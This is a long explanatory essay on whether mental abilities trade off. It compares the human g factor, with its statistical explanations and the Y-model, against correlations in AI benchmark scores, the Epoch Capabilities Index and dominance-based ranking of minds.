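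Chess engines have always played better than general language models. This gap doesn't show that being good at chess would make a language model worse at anything else, because developers have little reason to spend much training on chess when free engines already play better than any person. A general model could also run an engine as a tool, but then the engine would be choosing the moves.

Queen puts the engine's judgment into words, but it plays worse than the network inside it because its language model chooses the moves. Its rating is 290 points lower, so it would score about 16 points in 100 games against that network. A system that took its moves straight from the engine would avoid this loss, but explaining them well might be harder because the language model would have to justify choices it didn't make.

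### Proteins and robots

Specialists also lead at predicting the shapes of proteins. In a 2020 competition, the typical error of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 was about one ångström, roughly the width of an atom, while the next best entry's was nearly three times as large. Goldfeder and colleagues use AlphaFold as their main example of how a system can benefit from concentrating on one task, and LeCun says in his interview that the models that work well for proteins are "really specialized". All the leading entries were specialists, though, so the competition doesn't show how much worse a generalist would have been.

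AlphaFold 3, a later version from 2024, suggests that a system can gain some breadth without losing accuracy. It predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Josh Abramson and colleagues reported that this single model was more accurate than separate tools built for several of these tasks. It is more general than those tools, though still a specialist compared with a language model. The tasks have a lot in common, since the same physical forces hold all these molecules together.

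Controlling a robot has much less in common with writing text. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a test in which language models control a simulated humanoid robot on ten household and industrial tasks. A model practises each task five times and can keep only the notes and code it has written. It then attempts each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

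The test covers only language models, so it can't show how a system built for robots would compare. A fair comparison would also have to include the cost of training a specialist for each of the ten tasks.

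## Why human mental abilities rise together

People who do well at one kind of thinking tend to do well at others, which is the strongest evidence against the idea that abilities trade off. The British psychologist Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904, after finding that schoolchildren with good marks in one subject tended to have good marks in the rest. Researchers have since replicated it many times in different cultures and populations, according to *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*. Scores on different mental tests almost all correlate positively across people, which psychologists call the positive manifold.

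The general factor, or g, is the single statistical dimension that summarises these correlations. It is roughly the weighted average of test scores that captures as much of the difference between people as possible. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* reports that g typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in intelligence tests. If ten tests all correlated equally with one another, g would account for 40% of the variance when the correlations were about 0.33, and 60% when they were about 0.56.

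Correlations of this size still allow uneven profiles. If two tests correlate at 0.45, about 35% of the people who score above average on one score below average on the other.

### Four explanations

Spearman thought that a single cause, which he described as mental energy, contributes to performance on every test. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* recounts that others have proposed mental speed instead. If each test correlates with the common cause at 0.7, any two tests correlate at 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, compare the common-cause account to measuring the temperature in many places with several poor thermometers. The readings rise and fall together because the temperature affects them all.

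Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same correlations can arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 small processes, and people's skill at one is unrelated to their skill at another. Each test uses 50 of them, picked at random. Any two tests then share about 25 processes, half of those each test uses, so their scores correlate at about 0.5. This account is known as sampling.

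In a third account, mutualism, abilities help each other grow. A large vocabulary may make it easier to reason about a problem, for example, and good reasoning may make it easier to work out what new words mean. Van der Maas and others borrowed the mathematics from ecology, where it describes species that benefit from each other. With only two abilities, the growth of the first is

rate of growth of x₁ = a·x₁·(1 − x₁/K₁) + a·M·x₁·x₂/K₁

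Here K₁ is the level the first ability would reach on its own, a is its speed of growth, and M is how strongly the second ability helps it grow. Growth stops when x₁ = K₁ + M·x₂. If M is 0.25 in both directions and both abilities would reach 100 on their own, they reach 133 together. If someone's reasoning would reach 120 on its own and their vocabulary 100, they end up about 21 points higher in reasoning and 5 points higher in vocabulary than someone with 100 for both. Even if the two K values are unrelated across people, the final abilities correlate at 0.47.

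Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory, a new version of sampling theory, in 2016. In their account, most tests draw on the same few executive processes, such as controlling attention, as well as on skills specific to the test. Weakness in the executive processes can limit performance on the whole test, so a person with good spatial skills may still fail a spatial puzzle by losing track of the steps.

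Only the common-cause account treats g as one thing in the head. In the others it is a summary, like a share index, which rises when many companies do well but doesn't cause their success. The accounts also make different predictions:

| Account | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Common cause | Among people with the same amount of the common cause, tests with unrelated content don't correlate |
| Sampling | Two tests correlate more strongly the more processes they share |
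| Mutualism | Being good at one thing speeds up learning in others, so correlations grow during childhood |
| Process overlap | Tests that demand more executive control correlate more strongly with other tests |

After a century of research, psychologists still don't agree on what the common cause would be. In *More than “just 1 g”?*, Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026) argue that there are two general factors, one a cause and the other a summary. The sampling explanation has problems too. Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected that some very narrow tests are closely related to g, and that scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly although the tasks look nearly the same. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that these findings are robust.

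Test results from a single occasion may not be enough to tell whether abilities rise together because they help one another (mutualism) or because they share a single cause. When every ability helps every other equally, mutualism implies exactly the same correlations as a single common cause that affects every test equally.

### Whether abilities help each other grow

Following people over time can provide better evidence. Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, gave 784 people aged 14 to 25 a vocabulary test and a test of completing visual patterns. About a year and a half later, 563 of them took both tests again. People who started with better vocabulary improved more on the pattern test, and vice versa. The effects were small. Starting vocabulary explained about 4% of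 the differences in pattern-test gains, and starting pattern-test scores explained about 2% of the differences in vocabulary gains.

A mutualism model fitted the results better than both a model with only a common cause and one in which reasoning helps vocabulary but not the reverse. Kievit and colleagues still think it most likely that general differences exist from an early age and that mutual help then amplifies them.

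This evidence may be weaker than it looks. *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate* (2023) reanalysed the data and found that the method may have produced the effects. The original analysis compared people with the same starting score on the patterns. If two of them have very different vocabularies, the one with the smaller vocabulary is more likely to have scored well by luck, because the two abilities correlate, and so is more likely to score lower the next time. Better vocabulary would then seem to help with the patterns even if it had no effect. A 2026 study of 160 Chinese schoolchildren also reported that two abilities strengthened each other, but a comment published the same year, *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, disputes that conclusion.

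Evidence for the prediction that correlations grow during childhood is also weak. In *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025) analysed up to seven rounds of tests that 17,979 American children took from the start of kindergarten to the end of fifth grade. The relation between g and test scores showed no clear trend. In mathematics, it was 0.88 at the start and 0.84 at the end.

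Abilities specific to one subject became more important as the children got older. Specific mathematical ability explained almost none of the differences in mathematics scores at the start of kindergarten, but about 17% by fourth grade. This fits the idea that children develop particular skills through schooling and interest, but it doesn't show that their other skills suffered.

### How a tradeoff can hide behind a positive correlation

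As in the earlier example of six minds with different amounts of memory, abilities can correlate positively across people despite a strict tradeoff inside each one. The Y-model, which the biologists van Noordwijk and de Jong published in 1986, makes it possible to calculate when this happens. Suppose each person has a total resource R and devotes a share a of it to one ability and the rest to another:

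x = R·a

y = R·(1 − a)

Let R average 100 with a standard deviation (a measure of how much people differ) of 15. Let the share average 0.5 and be unrelated to R. The correlation between the two abilities then depends on how much the share varies:

| Standard deviation of the share | Correlation between x and y |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | +0.86 |
| 0.05 | +0.38 |
| 0.074 | 0 |
| 0.10 | −0.29 |

The tradeoff is equally steep in every row. A person with 100 units who moves ten from one ability to the other loses ten points in the first and gains ten in the second. The correlation changes sign when the share's standard deviation is about 15% of its average, the same percentage as for R.

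Nobody has measured R or the share in people. R could stand for anything that helps with many kinds of thinking, such as good health or good schooling. A few people, such as savants, have extremely uneven abilities, but they are too rare to affect the overall correlations much.

The model shows only that a hidden tradeoff is possible. Positive correlations would also appear if the abilities didn't compete. Better evidence comes from testing the same people before and after training, as researchers did with London's taxi drivers.

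### What remains after removing g

Researchers can also remove the general factor statistically and look for tradeoffs in what remains. They often use ability tilt, the difference between a person's scores on two tests. *Exploring the Relationship between Cognitive Ability Tilt and Job Performance* gives the example of two students who take the SAT, an American college admissions test. One scores 800 in mathematics and 600 in verbal ability, and the other scores 500 and 300. Both have a tilt of 200 points towards mathematics, although the first student scores 300 points higher in each subject.

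*Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* (Coyle, 2018) reviews research on what tilt predicts. Young people with a mathematical tilt more often chose degrees and jobs in science and engineering, while those with a verbal tilt more often chose the humanities. With g removed, a mathematical tilt also correlated with higher mathematical ability and lower verbal ability on other tests, with correlations averaging about 0.28 in absolute value. Coyle attributes this to investment, because time spent on mathematics is not available for reading. This would be a budget tradeoff, and someone with more time could get better at both.

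Coyle also cites a study by Johnson and Bouchard of 436 people, most of whom were twins raised apart or members of the twins' families. After g was removed, verbal abilities correlated at an average of −0.55 with spatial abilities and the ability to rotate shapes mentally.

These negative correlations are much weaker evidence of a tradeoff than they seem. Sorjonen, Melin and Nilsonne (2025), in *Still spurious*, point out that simple arithmetic can produce the correlations with tilt. If all scores are on the same standard scale, the expected correlation of a tilt X − Y with a third test Z is

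(correlation of X and Z − correlation of Y and Z) / √(2 × (1 − correlation of X and Y))

Suppose two mathematics tests correlate with each other at 0.8, as do two verbal tests, and each mathematics test correlates with each verbal test at 0.6. People who are good at mathematics are then usually good with words. But a tilt towards mathematics, measured as the score on one mathematics test minus the score on one verbal test, correlates at +0.22 with the other mathematics test and −0.22 with the other verbal test. The second correlation is negative only because the verbal tests correlate more strongly with each other than with the mathematics tests. Sorjonen and colleagues note that treating such a correlation as evidence of a tradeoff would also imply that some people have invested in a large head at the expense of verbal ability.

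Removing g has a similar effect. In the simplest case, subtracting each student's average from their two SAT scores leaves both students 100 points above their average in mathematics and 100 points below it in verbal. The two remainders are opposites whatever the original scores. With more tests the effect is weaker, but removing a common factor still forces some of the remaining correlations to be negative. A tradeoff would have to make the correlations more negative than removing g alone does.

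Specific abilities still help predict education, income and occupational status. In *More than General Intelligence*, Edwards and DeYoung (2026) analyzed ten tests taken by two generations of young Americans, 11,914 people in the older group and 7,008 in the younger. They separated g from three specific abilities: speed, technical knowledge, and being better at mathematics than at verbal tests. Together, the specific abilities were 30% to 57% as important as g for predicting the three outcomes. People with more technical knowledge than their g would suggest tended to have less education and lower-status jobs, but about the same income.

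Edwards and DeYoung suggest that the contrast between mathematical and verbal ability could reflect a tradeoff in how people spend their time. They also warn that their battery may have had too few tests to separate the two abilities properly. People with more technical knowledge tend to have less education, but this doesn't have to mean that there is a limit on how much one mind can learn. A simpler explanation is that people who like working with machines may leave school earlier to do so.

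### Weaker correlations among more able people

Spearman also noticed that mental tests correlate less strongly among more able people. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* describes an analysis of 10,535 Irish schoolchildren, divided into high and low scorers on a verbal reasoning test. One dimension explained 43.6% of the variance in seven other tests among the low scorers, but only 36.2% among the high scorers. If every pair of the seven tests correlated equally, the correlation would be about 0.34 among the low scorers and 0.26 among the high scorers.

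The lower correlations between abilities among more able people could be a sign that these people are closer to the limits of what a brain can do and have to specialise. The Y-model can also produce this pattern, because differences in how people divide their resources affect their scores more when they have more to divide. With a standard deviation of 0.05 for the share of resources given to one ability and a bell-shaped distribution of total resources (R), splitting people at the average R gives a correlation of +0.02 in the lower half and −0.21 in the upper half.

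But researchers dispute whether g has a weaker influence at higher ability. Coyle cites as support a review of 408 studies by Blum and Holling (2017), *Spearman's law of diminishing returns. A meta-analysis*. In Bardach and colleagues' data, 26 of 34 estimates pointed towards a weaker influence at higher ability, though most were small. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman’s law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, tested British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10. The general factor was stronger in the less able half at every age, but the difference was mostly too small to rule out chance.

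The stronger correlations among low scorers may also come from illness, low motivation or trouble with the language, rather than from how abilities work. Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, reproduced the pattern by simulating test results in which these problems affected some people more than others. Someone who is ill does badly on every test, which lowers all their scores at once and strengthens the correlations among low scorers.

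The weaker correlations are still positive. Among the Irish high scorers, those who did well on one test tended to do well on the others.

### From one species to all possible minds

The positive manifold, the tendency of scores on different mental tests to correlate positively, rules out some tradeoffs. If being good at mathematics usually made people much worse with words, and people differed mainly in which of the two they favoured, mathematical and verbal ability would be negatively correlated. The positive manifold also shows that a single number can summarise much of how people differ on many tests.

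But g describes differences between people, so a single mind has no g. If everyone had the same abilities, scores would differ only by chance and the correlations would disappear, even though each person could still solve the same problems. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* notes that g theory nevertheless interprets g as something within each person. Patterns across people also may not describe how one person changes. *Beyond Structure and Change* (2026) finds that g describes differences between children well but does not by itself organise each child's development.

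Human brains are also built to much the same plan, so comparisons between people mostly leave out differences in design. Kelly's argument concerns minds as different as those of a squirrel, an octopus and a machine, which may divide their resources in very different ways.

Suppose two species have the same distribution of R as before. One species devotes an average of 30% of R to the first ability and the other devotes 70%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points within each species. The two abilities correlate at +0.27 within each species, so a psychologist who tested only one of them would find a positive manifold. In a pooled sample with equal numbers of both species, the correlation is −0.77.

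Two species with different designs could sometimes still be ranked. If members of the second species had ten times as much of the resource, they would typically be ahead in both abilities, like mind D in the earlier example.

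## The general factor in AI benchmark scores

AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, just as people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the rest. Epoch AI compared how models rank on different benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings. Benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, correlated almost as strongly as benchmarks from the same category.

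### How principal component analysis works

Researchers often summarise such correlations with principal component analysis. The models are the test-takers and the benchmarks are the tests. The method has three steps:

1. Rescale the scores so that every benchmark has the same average and the same spread.
2. Find the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. This is the first component.
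3. Subtract everything the first component predicts, then look for the weighted sum that captures most of what remains. This is the second component, and so on.

The first component's share of the variance measures how well one number per model can stand in for the whole table of scores. If every pair of K benchmarks has the same correlation r, that share is

(1 + (K − 1) · r) / K

With five benchmarks, the first component accounts for 20% of the variance if the benchmarks are uncorrelated, 60% if every pair correlates at 0.5 and 92% if every pair correlates at 0.9. The share also falls as the number of benchmarks grows. At a correlation of 0.5, it is 60% with five benchmarks and about 50% with a hundred, so percentages from different studies are only roughly comparable.

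### How much one component explains

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests, after removing near-duplicates from an initial 3,862 models in a public repository. One general factor summarised much of the variation in scores. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on this factor, with diminishing returns. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning skill acquired from training data.

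Later researchers found a similar pattern with other models and tests. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, ran 65 models from 26 organisations on 163 tasks. They could predict a model's scores on 112 other tasks from its answers to just 16 well-chosen questions, with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used the largest sample, and Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used one of the smallest.

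| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | about 66% |
| Krumdick and colleagues | 65 | 163 | almost 70% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 18 at a time | 73% to 76% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

All of these shares are higher than the 40% to 60% typical for people. One component doesn't capture everything, though. Krumdick and colleagues found signs of up to three components, and Kearns found signs of five.

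### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI also publishes a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α · (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The method gives GPT-4 a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 2.65, so on a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, GPT-4 would score 31% and GPT-5 79%.

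The formula makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The original analysis covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but had only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs.

The method assumes that one number is enough, so producing an index doesn't show that the assumption is right. Its prediction errors are more informative. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variance on average. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

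### One deep ability or many separate ones

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined these differences with principal component analysis. The first component accounted for about half the variance, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. The second was only borderline significant. It had positive weights for tests of agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weights for tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all Claude models and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI, so a colleague of the analyst called it "Claude".

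The second component must have some negative weights because it has to be uncorrelated with the first, whose weights are all positive. A high score on the second component means only that a model is better at agentic work than at vision and mathematics, relative to its overall level. The negative weights therefore don't show that being good at agentic work makes a model bad at mathematics.

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and each needs its own data and training. In that world, scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers have the resources to work on all of them.

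Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI sees the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not turn out to be exceptional at advanced mathematics. If that is right, the tradeoff comes from the developer's limited budget for coding and mathematics data, and a developer with more money could buy more of both.

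One way to tell the worlds apart is to give models a test that developers haven't prepared them for. Haznitrama and colleagues tried something close to this with picture puzzles in which the model must find the missing piece of a pattern. Puzzle scores were almost unrelated to the models' average scores on standard benchmarks (a correlation of 0.09). That seems to favour the contingent world, but with only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to +0.7.

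### Why scores might rise together

Release date accounts for part of the general factor. Newer models are better at almost everything, so a sample that runs from GPT-2 to the models of 2025 will show high correlations between almost any two benchmarks. Krakauer corrected for this by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing how far each model was above or below it. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between the five benchmarks stayed positive, so a model that scored above the trend on one benchmark tended to do so on the others.

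The number of parameters in a model also explains some of the correlation between scores. Kearns examined 19 types of problem, including sarcasm, logic and counting objects, and found an average correlation of 0.64. After he adjusted for model size, the average fell to 0.48, and the correlations for a few pairs became slightly negative. He concludes that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for scale, but his results suggest that scale is only part of the explanation, because most of the correlation remained and size accounted for only about half the variance in his main factor.

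Parameters are a resource that abilities may have to share, as in the Y-model, so a general factor that comes from differences in size is compatible with tradeoffs among models of the same size. The remaining correlation of 0.48 suggests that such tradeoffs don't dominate, but models of the same size can still differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training data.

Models are also less independent than people. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyses more than 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard and notes that many are modified copies of a few base models. Treating these copies as independent makes the results look more certain than they are and gives large model families too much influence. Ilić and Gignac got very similar results whether they kept 591, 1,599 or 2,415 models, so near-duplicates probably don't create the general factor. But even models from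 unrelated developers aren't fully independent, because they are trained on much of the same internet text.

The choice of benchmarks also matters because developers work to improve scores on well-known tests, which could make those scores rise together even if the underlying abilities had little in common.

### Krakauer's falling first component

David Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, argues that AI models have recently become more specialised. He collected results for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, then divided the models into four periods. For each period, he analysed the models with scores on all four benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

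| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the high point to all developers following the same recipe of larger models and more data. The decline came as they tried different designs and introduced models that reason at length.

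The fall to 64% is very weak evidence of specialisation, because it is based on only four models. With so few models, the correlation between two unrelated benchmarks is about equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and +1. Four unrelated benchmarks would therefore give a first component that explains about 60% of the variance on average, by chance. Krakauer treats the last period as descriptive, since his significance test doesn't work with four models and four benchmarks.

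He puts more weight on the fall from the second period to the third. With GPQA Diamond's science questions as a fifth benchmark, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77%. Each period had seven models. Specialisation could explain the fall, but so could scores nearing 100%. When most models score that high on a benchmark, the remaining differences are small and depend more on luck and faulty questions, which lowers the correlations between benchmarks. The correlations can also fall because the models in a period are closer together in overall capability.

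Even in the last period, the correlations were still positive on average.

### Negative correlations that the method creates

Krakauer's most direct evidence for tradeoffs comes from removing the general factor. Across the 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks, all ten correlations between benchmarks were positive. After he subtracted the first component, seven were negative, and the average was −0.24. He concludes that, apart from the general factor, models gain in one capability at the expense of another.

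But the subtraction itself makes the average negative. When all benchmarks have equal weight in the first component, removing it amounts to subtracting each model's average score from each of its rescaled scores. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to zero, so a model that is above its own average on some benchmarks must be below it on others.

The size of the effect follows from this. Let v be the variance of each remainder and c the average covariance between two of them. Since the K remainders always add up to zero, the variance of their sum is also zero:

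K · v + K · (K − 1) · c = 0

c / v = −1 / (K − 1)

The ratio c/v is the average correlation. It is −1 for two benchmarks, as with the two SAT scores in the previous section, and −0.25 for five. The five weights in Krakauer's analysis were between 0.44 and 0.46, close to the 0.447 that each would be if they were equal. The method would therefore produce an average very close to his −0.24 from any five benchmarks with such similar weights, whether or not the abilities compete.

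Krakauer found that seven of the ten correlations were negative, which isn't suspicious either. If the remainders were pure noise, eight or nine would typically be negative in a sample of 19 models.

### What the individual pairs show

The individual correlations vary much more around −0.25 than noise would easily explain:

| Pair of benchmarks | Correlation after removing the first component |
|---|---|
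| MATH and GPQA Diamond | +0.59 |
| GSM8K and HumanEval | +0.53 |
| MMLU and HumanEval | −0.40 |
| HumanEval and GPQA Diamond | −0.68 |
| GSM8K and GPQA Diamond | −0.80 |

Krakauer interprets this as two groups of abilities, one for reasoning and one for carrying out procedures. His significance test found no second component, but it could hardly have done so because the first was so large. The sizes of all five components add up to about 5, and the first was 4.5. That left about 0.5 for the other four, while the second needed at least 1.48 to pass.

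So there may well be a real pattern, but it need not come from a tradeoff. The two groups also differ in difficulty, since school arithmetic and short programs are easier for models than competition mathematics and advanced science. A difference in difficulty can produce the same pattern even if models have only one ability. Suppose five models take two easy benchmarks and two hard ones, and their scores follow the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with difficulties of 1 and 3 and a slope of 2:

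| Model's capability | Score on each easy benchmark | Score on each hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | 98% | 50% |
| 4 | 100% | 88% |

A more capable model does better on every benchmark, and scores on the easy and hard benchmarks correlate at 0.74. But removing the first component leaves correlations of +1 within each group of benchmarks and −1 between the two groups, because scores on the easy benchmarks rise first and then level off, while scores on the hard ones start rising later. Models of middling capability therefore look like specialists in easy problems.

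Krakauer also found that some of the negative correlations persisted from the second period to the third, which he sees as a sign of real conflicts within the models. In the four-benchmark version, four of the six pairs kept the same sign, all negative. But with four benchmarks the method forces the average correlation to about −0.33, so several negative pairs should appear in both periods anyway. The positive correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond was much less stable, falling from 0.92 to 0.13.

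The correlations that Krakauer adjusted only for release date don't have this problem, because he didn't subtract the general factor from them. With only the release-date adjustment, GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, the pair with the most negative correlation in the table, correlate at +0.47. Models that were unusually good at school arithmetic for their release date also tended to be unusually good at advanced science.

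Hardy and colleagues report a possible conflict in a much larger sample. They separated a general factor from factors specific to each of six benchmarks, and found that improvement with model size on one benchmark can accompany worse performance on another. Some further training methods also seem to help on one benchmark and hurt on another. But unlike the experiments on negative transfer, these results come from comparing different models that other people built for their own purposes.

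### Humans and models on four axes

All of these analyses compare AI models only with one another. Adding people makes a single scale fit much worse, because no single ranking of people and models can match the results on both the ARC-AGI and GPQA benchmarks. Most people find ARC-AGI's visual puzzles easy but do little better than guessing on GPQA's science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern.

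In August 2026, researchers tried to solve this by extending the Epoch Capabilities Index from one ability to four. They included nine levels of human performance, from an average person to a committee of experts, and named each ability after the benchmarks that depended on it most:

| Ability | Best AI models compared with people |
|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles ("fluid intelligence") | Probably above the average person but below experts |
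| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Probably above every human level |
| Long tasks on a computer ("agentic capabilities") | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Older question-answering tests | Unknown, because nobody had tested the newest models on them |

The four-ability version predicted held-out scores much better than the single index did. But only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark had scores, and the calculation didn't give a single answer until the researchers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human levels differently, mainly for long computer tasks.

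The differences between people and models may come from differences in practice rather than a tradeoff. People learn to see and handle objects from birth, while language models learn mostly from text.

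## Comparing minds that are each better at something

Dominance can rank some pairs of minds even when no single ranking fits all the test results, as with people and AI models, but it leaves other pairs unranked. Mathematicians call a ranking like this a partial order. Ancestry is an example. A grandmother is an ancestor of her granddaughter, but neither of two cousins is an ancestor of the other.

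### What different weightings agree on

These three invented minds have scores in three abilities. The last two columns add up the scores in different ways:

| Mind | Mathematics | Language | Planning | Total if mathematics counts double | Total if language counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 90 | 50 | 60 | 290 | 250 |
| F | 50 | 80 | 70 | 250 | 280 |
| G | 80 | 45 | 55 | 260 | 225 |

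F ranks last if mathematics counts double and first if language counts double. An engineering firm might reasonably prefer the first weighting and a publisher the second. But E beats G under both because E dominates G, scoring 10 points higher in mathematics and 5 points higher in each other ability. E's total is therefore higher than G's for any positive weights.

When neither mind dominates, as with E and F, each ranks higher under a weighting that puts enough weight on an ability in which it leads. So all positive weightings agree on which of two minds is ahead only if one dominates the other.

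Establishing dominance also requires only that each test put the minds in the right order. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, argues that scores can usually show which of two models is better but not by how much. Someone who gets six questions out of ten right is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but not necessarily 50% better. Suppose a different mathematics test puts the three minds in the same order but gives E 60, G 55 and F 50. E still dominates G, but F now beats E by 250 to 230 even if mathematics counts double.

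Philosophers have studied the same problem for other concepts with several dimensions, such as democracy and welfare. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, discuss a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya about dimensions measured on different types of scale. For example, one dimension might only put things in order, while another also shows how many times larger one thing is than another. According to the theorem, no rule that ranks every pair of things can meet all of several plausible conditions, including that a change of units makes no difference and that no group of dimensions decides everything.

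One way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to leave some pairs of minds unranked, which allows a rule based on dominance alone. Hedden and Nebel prefer to keep complete rankings and argue that the theorem relies on too restrictive a view of measurement. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether a single intelligence scale is possible.

### How often one mind dominates another

Suppose two minds are picked at random, their abilities are unrelated, and there are no ties. Each mind has a 1/2 chance of being ahead in any one ability, so its chance of being ahead in all d abilities is (1/2)^d. Either mind could be the one that is ahead, which doubles the probability:

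probability of dominance = 2 · (1/2)^d = 2^(1−d)

One mind dominates another if it is better at every ability. If abilities vary independently and there are no ties, the chance that one of two randomly chosen minds dominates the other is 1/2 for two abilities, 1/16 for five and 1/512 for ten. A hundred minds with ten abilities form 4,950 pairs, and dominance would rank only about ten of them.

Positive correlations make dominance much more common. Suppose half of the variation in each ability is shared by all ten and the other half is specific to that ability, so every pair correlates at 0.5. One mind is ahead in everything if its lead in the shared part exceeds each of its ten shortfalls in the specific parts, counting a lead there as a negative shortfall. These eleven numbers are unrelated and vary equally, so the lead in the shared part is the largest one time in eleven. The other mind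 has the same chance, so the probability that one dominates the other is 2/11, or about 18%.

With ten abilities that follow bell-shaped distributions, the chances are:

| Correlation between every two abilities | Chance that one of two random minds dominates |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 18% |
| 0.73 (the median between AI benchmarks) | 38% |
| 0.9 | 61% |

A large gap in resources can also let one mind dominate another, even with a strict budget tradeoff. The dominant mind scores at least as high on every ability and higher on at least one. Suppose every mind divides all its resources among ten abilities, gives each between 5% and 20%, and gains one point per unit. Two minds with equal resources have equal total scores, so neither can dominate the other. But a mind with four times the resources of another always dominates it, because even 5% of the larger mind's resources is as much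 as the smaller mind can put into any one ability.

A mind with more resources can outperform a smaller one at every ability only if it devotes some of them to each ability. A system that devotes none to handling objects won't outperform a toddler at that, however large its total resources.

### When every possible task counts

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no agent dominates any other across all the environments a computer could simulate. If two agents behave differently, they choose different actions in some situation. One environment can lead to this situation and then give reward forever after one action and never after the other. A second environment can do the reverse.

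In Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence, the weight of each environment depends on the choice of a reference computer. Leike and Hutter also show that a suitably odd choice produces weights that give an agent that does nothing almost the highest possible score.

These environments are contrived, since no real job rewards one arbitrary movement indefinitely. But the result shows that we can compare minds by dominance only if we choose a narrower set of tasks.

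### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that any choice of tasks and weights for a single intelligence score is arbitrary. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. To turn this into one number, someone would have to sort all possible tasks into types, decide how much weight to give each type and combine the results. If one method gave a system an intelligence of 3.56, another about equally plausible method would give a very different figure.

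They also object to using human performance as the standard. People call a chess program narrow because it couldn't find its way to city hall, but by a dolphin's standard people are narrow too, because they can't communicate by echolocation. The human standard also shifts, since mastering chess stopped counting as a sign of high intelligence once machines did it. IQ tests don't solve the problem either. Language models can score above the human average on them, but the evidence linking scores to wider abilities comes only from humans.

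Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and subhuman at others, and to make surprising mistakes even in subjects where it excels. They base this prediction on how differently AI systems are built and trained, so it doesn't depend on Kelly's claim that abilities trade off.

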